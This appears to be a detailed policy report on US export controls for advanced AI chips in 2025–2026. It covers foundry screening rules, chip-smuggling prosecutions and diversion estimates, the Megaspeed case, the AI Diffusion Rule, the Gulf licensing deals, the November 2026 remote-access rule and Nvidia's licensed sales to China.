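The foundry can work out the transistor count without the customer's design by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million, so a single die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimeters. Huawei's AI dies are larger than that. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer. If the rule had existed earlier, TSMC would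 have needed a license for the dies regardless of what Sophgo told it about their performance.

A chip that overcomes the presumption remains subject to the ordinary limits. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its H200 still falls under 3A090 because of its actual speed.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers, and send a form about each designer. On the form, the foundry answers questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If either answer is yes, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

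BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for the approved list and would have kept authorized status for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications.

### What changed in November 2026

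The new remote access rule also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, reports that a transistor count no longer helps if either is in China, another country of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In those cases, only the route through an approved or authorized designer remains. The change was meant to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing an AI chip into parts that each fell below the limit.

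The change affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. A startup in Singapore must now join the approved list or apply for a license even if its chip has only 5 billion transistors, because authorized status is not open to Singaporean companies. Chinese designers cannot join the approved list, so they appear to need a license for any logic chip that a foreign foundry makes for them with an advanced process, including chips for phones and cars.

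Some packaging companies will lose business too, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the packaging route. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean.

Until at least the end of 2026, a front company in Taiwan or Europe could still pass as an authorized designer by hiding its Chinese owner. The quarterly reports might expose it, but only if BIS has enough staff to follow up on them.

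### Prosecutions over smuggled chips and servers

Foundry checks can't stop someone from buying a finished Nvidia server and sending it on to China. These are the main criminal cases that American and Singaporean prosecutors brought in 2025 and 2026:

| Place and date | Alleged quantity | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Fraud charges against three men; one, the head of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty |
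| California, August 2025 | Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Charges against two people |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; officials stopped shipments of H100s and H200s | Charges against four people |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas by a company and its owner; charges against two other people |
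| New York, March 2026 | At least $510 million worth of servers diverted | One defendant awaiting trial and two fugitives |
| Georgia, March 2026 | Attempts to buy 1,250 servers | Charges against three people; both sales failed |

The New York case is the largest. Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring with an employee in Taiwan and a broker to divert the company's servers to China. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators, according to StratNews Global.

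In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be the end user. The most specific allegation is that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

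Prosecutors also say that the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to deceive the server maker's auditors in August 2025, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Counting servers in a warehouse is therefore a weak check. Electricity use may be harder to fake. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts. The reported buyer was a company in Bangkok, and all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred megawatts.

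In the Georgia case, private companies' checks seem to have worked. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 and paid more than $20 million of it. The server maker noticed that someone he had added to an email thread worked for a company in China. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. A later order for 500 servers in another Thai company's name also fell through.

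### How many chips have reached China?

Court cases cover only the deals that investigators have found, so analysts have tried to estimate the total. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It relied mainly on press reports of smuggling and evidence about sellers in China. The range is wide because sellers exaggerate and many deals never become public.

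Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz infers that the gap could be smuggled chips. This is plausible because importers have little reason to hide AI chips from Chinese customs, which does not enforce American law. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons too.

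The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) repeated the firm's finding that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving the supply chain with the number in known data centers outside China, and finds far too few in the data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put the total at up to 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and the rest of the server, which would put the total closer to 1.1 million.

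SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying subscribers, but it has published some evidence from trade records. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The figures also include ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

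That sum gives a rough check on the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts, depending on the model. The public figures are good evidence of a large trade in 2026, but they account for less than a third of SemiAnalysis's total. The rest includes chips from earlier years and depends on private data.

The think tank's middle estimate for 2024 would come to about 0.2 gigawatts if all the chips were H100s. Because it covers only that year, it could be consistent with the SemiAnalysis figure, but only if smuggling grew a lot afterwards.

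Grunewald thinks that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips may well be a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but their share of China's supply is what matters for the controls.

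### Megaspeed

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some chips to China, which the company categorically denies.

Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to the official timeline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents carried out an inspection in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

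Late in 2025 Nvidia checked Megaspeed's chips at the American government's request. It found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. If Nvidia is right, the gap in its first count is not evidence of smuggling. Outsiders cannot check Nvidia's later claim without the records of what it found.

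On December 8, 2026, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the New York case when they charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, with conspiracy. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that Shao allegedly financed the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. The accusation is much more specific than the "risk" of diversion that BIS cited when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November. It remains unproven, and Shao is a fugitive.

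Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, shows how hard it is to identify a chip's real customer. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

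### What Nvidia and Commerce knew

Huang had long insisted that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. He changed his position on December 1, in an 11-hour closed interview with two House committees, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee in public that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

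Nvidia could have followed the law even if its chips were smuggled, because other companies build them into servers and resell them. But under the EAR a seller can't ignore a high probability that a buyer will divert its goods, so whether Nvidia complied depends largely on what it knew about its customers. Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections at which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". That supports his claim that Nvidia acted once it became suspicious, but gives little information about the checks Nvidia made before selling Megaspeed so many chips. House Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know what those checks were, or how many chips Megaspeed had bought.

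At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. He replied, "Not that I recall," according to CBS News. He also described software that Nvidia has developed to help locate its chips.

Members of both parties are now asking what the Commerce Department did. House Democrats demanded records by December 1 on whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. They are responding to reports that Nvidia's top lawyer called Commerce officials after Alice Huang was detained in Singapore, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. The order of events does not prove that the call had any effect. Lutnick has said he will testify at the Senate hearing on December 17.

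Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, told Lutnick to preserve Commerce's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Scott also asked for a list of every is-informed letter BIS had issued since the start of 2025. Such a letter could have restricted Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed without an Entity List decision or a criminal case. Nvidia says Megaspeed was never the subject of one. If so, Commerce left Nvidia free to keep supplying Megaspeed during an investigation that began in 2024, until Nvidia itself decided to stop.

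## Deciding which countries and data centers may have the chips

The United States has tried three ways of deciding who outside China may hold AI chips. In January 2025 it set caps for most of the world but never enforced them. It then made deals with individual governments. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for chips going to five more countries and to data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Before then, a company in Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba.

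### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Earlier rules tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China and other countries of concern, while this one dealt with large clusters anywhere in the world. BIS reasoned that developers need such clusters to train the most advanced models, so a government that controls where the clusters go can largely control where those models are developed. It also thought that every export carried some risk of theft or diversion, even a sale to a trusted company in an allied country. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips.

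BIS therefore required a license for every destination, and then made exceptions according to where the buyer was:

- **The United States and 18 partners.** These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered there could buy as many chips as they wanted without a license, if they certified how they would use them.
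- **China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.** The presumption of denial stayed in place.
- **Everyone else.** More than 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on quantity.

BIS chose the partners because they had safeguards against diversion and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among them.

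### The caps in H100s

Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap works out to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS could double a country's cap if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The basic cap was the same for India as for Iceland. It limited computing power rather than the number of chips, so newer chips would have used it up faster. It would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

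An exception let each buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, and these orders did not count toward the national cap. The exporter had to sell directly to the final owner, who had to certify that it was within its limit. Even so, 30 front companies could together have collected about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the basic cap for a country, though BIS would have received notice of every shipment above about 200 H100s.

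| Allowance | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, late 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

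### Validated data centers

The last three rows of the table are for data center companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted. In October 2024, BIS extended validated end-user status, which it already used for chip factories, to data centers. The status covered AI chips and nearly any other controlled item a data center needed. The diffusion framework later divided it into two kinds.

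Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. One approval would let a company build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, if it told BIS about each new site 180 days before chips went there. The company could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the partner group, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have had up to 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 in middle-group countries and at most 70,000 in any one of those countries, such as Malaysia.

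Companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries could apply for national status, but each approval covered only one country. BIS raised the limit every quarter through the end of 2026, aiming to keep it about 12 months behind the size of cluster needed to train the most advanced models. Jake Sullivan had rejected such a "sliding scale" for China in 2022, but BIS was now applying one to companies in India and Poland.

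Chips held by national validated end users did not count toward the country cap, and one country could have several such users. Three in Malaysia could together have held about 960,000 H100s in 2027. The country caps were therefore much looser than they appeared, and served partly to push data center companies to apply for approval and accept its security conditions.

Those conditions would have been expensive to meet. An operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud systems that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and control access to its buildings and chips. Applicants for national status also had to disclose their business with government and military organizations in the embargoed countries. The baseline security obligations were due to begin on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*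 (2025).

### A control on model weights

The framework also created the first export control on AI models themselves, under a new entry, 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who obtains the weights can quickly copy them and run the model without paying to train it, so BIS wanted developers to store them abroad only under strict security.

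The framework exempted models whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a thief would gain little from them. It added no limits on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Poland could still have paid to use an American chatbot.

### Objections to the framework

Nvidia called the framework "misguided" and complained that the outgoing administration had written more than 200 pages of rules in secret. Oracle warned that the framework would give Chinese suppliers most of the world's AI chip market. Microsoft could accept the security conditions, but its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the quantity limits on the middle group. He argued that countries would turn to China if they couldn't count on American chips.

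At the time, China had few chips to offer the capped countries, because Chinese companies wanted all the chips Huawei could make. But governments plan data centers years ahead, and a country that expected to reach its cap in 2027 had reason to consider a second supplier.

The middle-group countries objected to their status as much as to the limits on chips. The European Commission said EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits, because the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. For Poland, the insult would have been greater than the practical harm, since a Polish company could have rented chips in Germany for almost anything short of training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Still, BIS had no good public explanation for trusting Italy and not Poland, and its criteria included no test that an excluded government could work toward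 passing.

### May 2025: no enforcement, new guidance

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. It did not remove the text from the regulations, and CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of them still contained the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. In one, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend processors could violate American export rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips, or the tools to make them, in breach of those rules, and the EAR forbid dealing in illegally exported goods. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then softened the wording after China protested.

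A second document, on renting chips, said that a supplier might need a license to send chips to a cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train models for Chinese customers and that those models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial work for Alibaba did not meet that test. A third document listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data center without the power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered.

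For most countries, this left the rules from before January 2025 in place. Exporters needed licenses for China, for several dozen countries that BIS had added in 2023, and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not among those countries.

### The Gulf agreements

Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed licenses to get the chips, and President Trump visited both countries in May 2025. During the trip, Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president announced a data center campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of it.

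Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, one year's imports would be ten times the diffusion framework's three-year basic cap for the country. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

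The licenses came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. If we count each chip at the B200's speed, that is about 1.26 billion TPP per company, well above the old basic cap for a whole country. This total is closer to the 1.58 billion TPP that the framework would have allowed a national validated end user at the time, so G42 might have received a similar number of chips under the Biden rules if it had passed the vetting.

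Supporters of the deals argued that the Gulf states had the money and electricity to build large data centers with or without American help, and that American companies should get the business. Critics worried about G42's past ties to China and about moving so much computing abroad. David Sacks, the White House adviser, replied that AI servers are too big to smuggle easily and that an inspector could count them. The replica servers in the New York smuggling case make counting look less reliable.

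A deal with one government can fit that country's circumstances better than a uniform cap. It also lets the United States trade chip licenses for investment, and other governments can't tell from a press release what they must do to get the same terms.

### Promoting the American "stack"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. The order directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete AI packages, including chips, networking, data, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The program is meant to get countries building on American technology before Huawei can offer a full alternative.

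The order did not relax export controls, so a company in the program still needs a license wherever the EAR require one. In October 2025 Commerce asked the public how the program should work, including what a consortium should look like and which countries to favor. The program's natural customers include countries in Southeast Asia, but the November 2026 rule made it harder to sell to them. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a possible conflict between the rule and US technology diplomacy in the region.

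### Five more countries

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, removed most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights. It kept the license requirement for the countries BIS had added in 2023 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

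This requirement does not apply to a buyer in the five countries if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must report on the sales, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep expanding while local operators wait for licenses.

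The exclusion makes sense if the main worry is front companies, because American prosecutors can easily reach Microsoft. But the rule sorts buyers by nationality rather than by how well they guard their chips, so a Singaporean bank with excellent security needs a license while an American startup with poor security does not. The diffusion framework would have given the bank two ways to avoid an individual license, the small-order exception and national validated status. With the small-order exception gone, even a university in Bangkok appears to need a license for a single server of H100s.

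### Renting chips to Chinese companies

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a data center could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that no one could legally have shipped to it. The new rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data center.

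A supplier now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will give companies headquartered in China, or another embargoed country, access to more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can therefore provide these customers with at most 757 H100s. These fill about 95 eight-chip servers, which need roughly one megawatt. The limit for B200s is about 333.

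The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 come to 2.7 times the new threshold. The company reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 757 chips it would have taken about five months instead of two. A larger model is a different matter. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit arithmetic, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (757 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds

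or more than ten years. The diffusion framework had asked buyers in partner countries not to rent out enough computing to train a model of that size, so the new limit is far stricter for Chinese customers.

Companies cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among sites that work together. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators and have 15,000 in total. The rule therefore restricts training much more effectively than use, because the company would struggle to train one large model across so many separate sites but could answer users' questions well by running a copy of the model at each one.

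### What operators have to know

The requirement depends on the supplier's knowledge, which the EAR defines broadly, so suppliers and data centers must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. This is hard for a cloud company that sells through resellers, because the Chinese user may have no contract with the cloud company itself.

The license requirement continues after delivery. If an operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent, it needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand. The requirement still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server, because the usual de minimis exemption does not cover them.

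American buyers are exempt only from the five-country requirement. Microsoft, for example, can receive chips in Malaysia without a license unless it will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold.

The rule has some gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos on a social media app or products in an online store, because BIS does not think they pose the same security threat. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a cluster that ranks videos during the day is training a language model at night. The rule also does not cover chips outside 3A090, so a data center with only H20s could serve any number of Chinese customers. And it applies to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it. This is one reason some members of Congress want a law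 that covers remote access directly.

BIS will review applications involving chips that Chinese companies would rent in foreign data centers case by case. It is stricter when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips in the same data center, and usually applies a presumption of denial. Officials have more control over rented chips than sold ones because the data center's operator can cut off a customer's access.

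### The 90-day deadline and early reactions

Operators of data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". For an operator that needs new chips every year, losing its supply could be worse than a fine. Chips already in transit on November 19 had about a month to arrive under the old rules.

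Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may have to defend what they did before the rule existed. The firm expects the threshold and the counting of linked sites to matter most to the industry, and suggests addressing both issues in comments, which are open until January 19.

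Singapore said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for its companies. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China and would look more closely at data centers (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. The governments had reason to be careful in public because BIS had threatened import restrictions and further license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

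Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific data centers, pointed out that the rule was still interim. Even so, by early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure covers less than three weeks, and a delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a license. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may do more of their training in China and run the finished models abroad, which fits how the threshold works.

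### Comparing the three approaches

| | Diffusion framework | Separate deals, May 2025 to November 2026 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Worldwide, with caps for more than 100 countries | Countries already under license, plus Chinese-headquartered buyers | The same, plus five countries and large rentals to Chinese companies |
| Paperwork | Heavy for cloud companies, light for small buyers | Light for most buyers, slow for the Gulf | Heavy for non-American buyers in the five countries and for anyone with Chinese customers |
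| Easiest way around it | Many small orders through front companies | Buy or rent in an uncontrolled country | Move to an unlisted country, or rent below the threshold at many sites |

The diffusion framework would have been the hardest of the three to avoid by changing countries, because nearly every other country a buyer could have chosen also had a cap. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips. If they had all been H100s bound for Malaysia, they would have been nearly three times the country's basic cap, so the company would have needed validated status, and BIS would have examined its owners first. The framework would also have required a lot of paperwork, much of it from companies in countries such as Switzerland that nobody suspected of smuggling.

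The November 2026 rule puts more of the burden where officials have seen diversion. It is still long, at 132 pages (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and it requires data centers worldwide to research who owns their customers. Its weakness is that BIS can close a new diversion route only after noticing it. For example, a front company that can no longer buy chips in Malaysia can register in the Philippines, and the Secretary can add the Philippines to the list only after someone discovers the move.

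## Nvidia's China chips: licenses, refusals and payments to the government

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling one chip model to China, offered to license it for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to license another with almost seven times the computing power. The published limits in 3A090 stayed the same throughout, and US officials changed only how they used their discretion over licenses. China's government blocked most of the sales that US officials allowed.

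### The H20 letter, April 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 limits, so it could sell the chip in China without a license. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed one, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The official reason, according to Mobile World Live, was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

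The 2022 rule on Chinese supercomputers applied only if the seller knew about the buyer's plans. A policy group quoted by Fidelity thought that the cluster DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had probably already broken that rule. The new requirement covered every Chinese buyer, so officials no longer had to show what a seller knew.

Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on H20s it had made or ordered parts for, but the final charge was $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips earlier in the same quarter (Nvidia, 2025). An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live doubted that Nvidia could sell the rest elsewhere, because the H20 had so little computing power. The next quarter, however, one customer outside China bought about $650 million worth.

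### The July reversal and the 15 percent share

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted. The chip had not changed since April, but the United States and China had made progress in trade talks. The government began issuing the licenses in August, after Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

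The arrangement was informal. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (August 27, 2025), finance chief Colette Kress told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent. The government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, and Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses.

Kress thought Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. It sold about $50 million worth, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The government's share of that would have been $7.5 million at most.

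### Why Chinese companies didn't buy the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors". Nvidia denied that it did. Members of Congress had proposed making chipmakers add location tracking to their products, and Nvidia later told investors that these proposals had prompted the regulator's questions. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials were insulted by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted", and that they pressed companies to avoid the H20.

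In September, China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken a promise to treat Chinese customers fairly by selling them the weaker chips that American law required. Nvidia had made the promise when China approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020.

Any one of three motives could have led China to discourage purchases: protecting Huawei's sales, gaining leverage in trade talks or avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off. The H20 was also fairly easy to refuse because Huawei's best processor had more than five times its TPP, although Huawei could make only a limited number.

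### Trump allows the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," according to ArcaMax. The H200 has faster memory and far more computing power than the H20.

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with its rule on case-by-case review. The table compares the manufacturers' figures for three chips with the rule's limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s:

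| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 99.5% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

The TPP limit seems to have been set around AMD's chip. A new chip could be a third faster than the H200 without exceeding that limit. The restriction to chips already on sale in the United States appears only in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself, so the main obstacle to a new chip made for China is the limit on volume.

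### The conditions for an H200 license

The 50 percent cap is measured in the total computing power of each product shipped. American shipments count from the product's launch to the date of the license application. Nvidia would therefore need to have shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers before it could export 600,000 to China. Once those customers move on to newer chips, the allowance for China almost stops growing.

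The exporter must promise not to delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, including newer models. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not use foundry capacity that could have made equally or more advanced chips for American users. Read strictly, the second condition is very hard to meet with newly made H200s, because TSMC makes H200s and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. It is much easier to meet with chips already in stock.

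**Customers.** The buyer can't be a military end user, and the exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its buildings. The exporter must list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on H200s. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, and BIS would struggle to prove which chips they had used.

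The laboratory that tests the chips must be American and have no financial interest in the sale. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The test does not cover how the buyer will use them.

An applicant can get case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before export. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips would probably let China overtake the United States in AI.

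### 879,868 approved chips

ECRA normally keeps license applications confidential, but Commerce must give them to the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committees on request. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren had already used this power to demand records on the H200 decision, according to Meeks's office. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a set of such records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the act.

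Records for December 2025 through May 2026 show that companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868, about 26 percent. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

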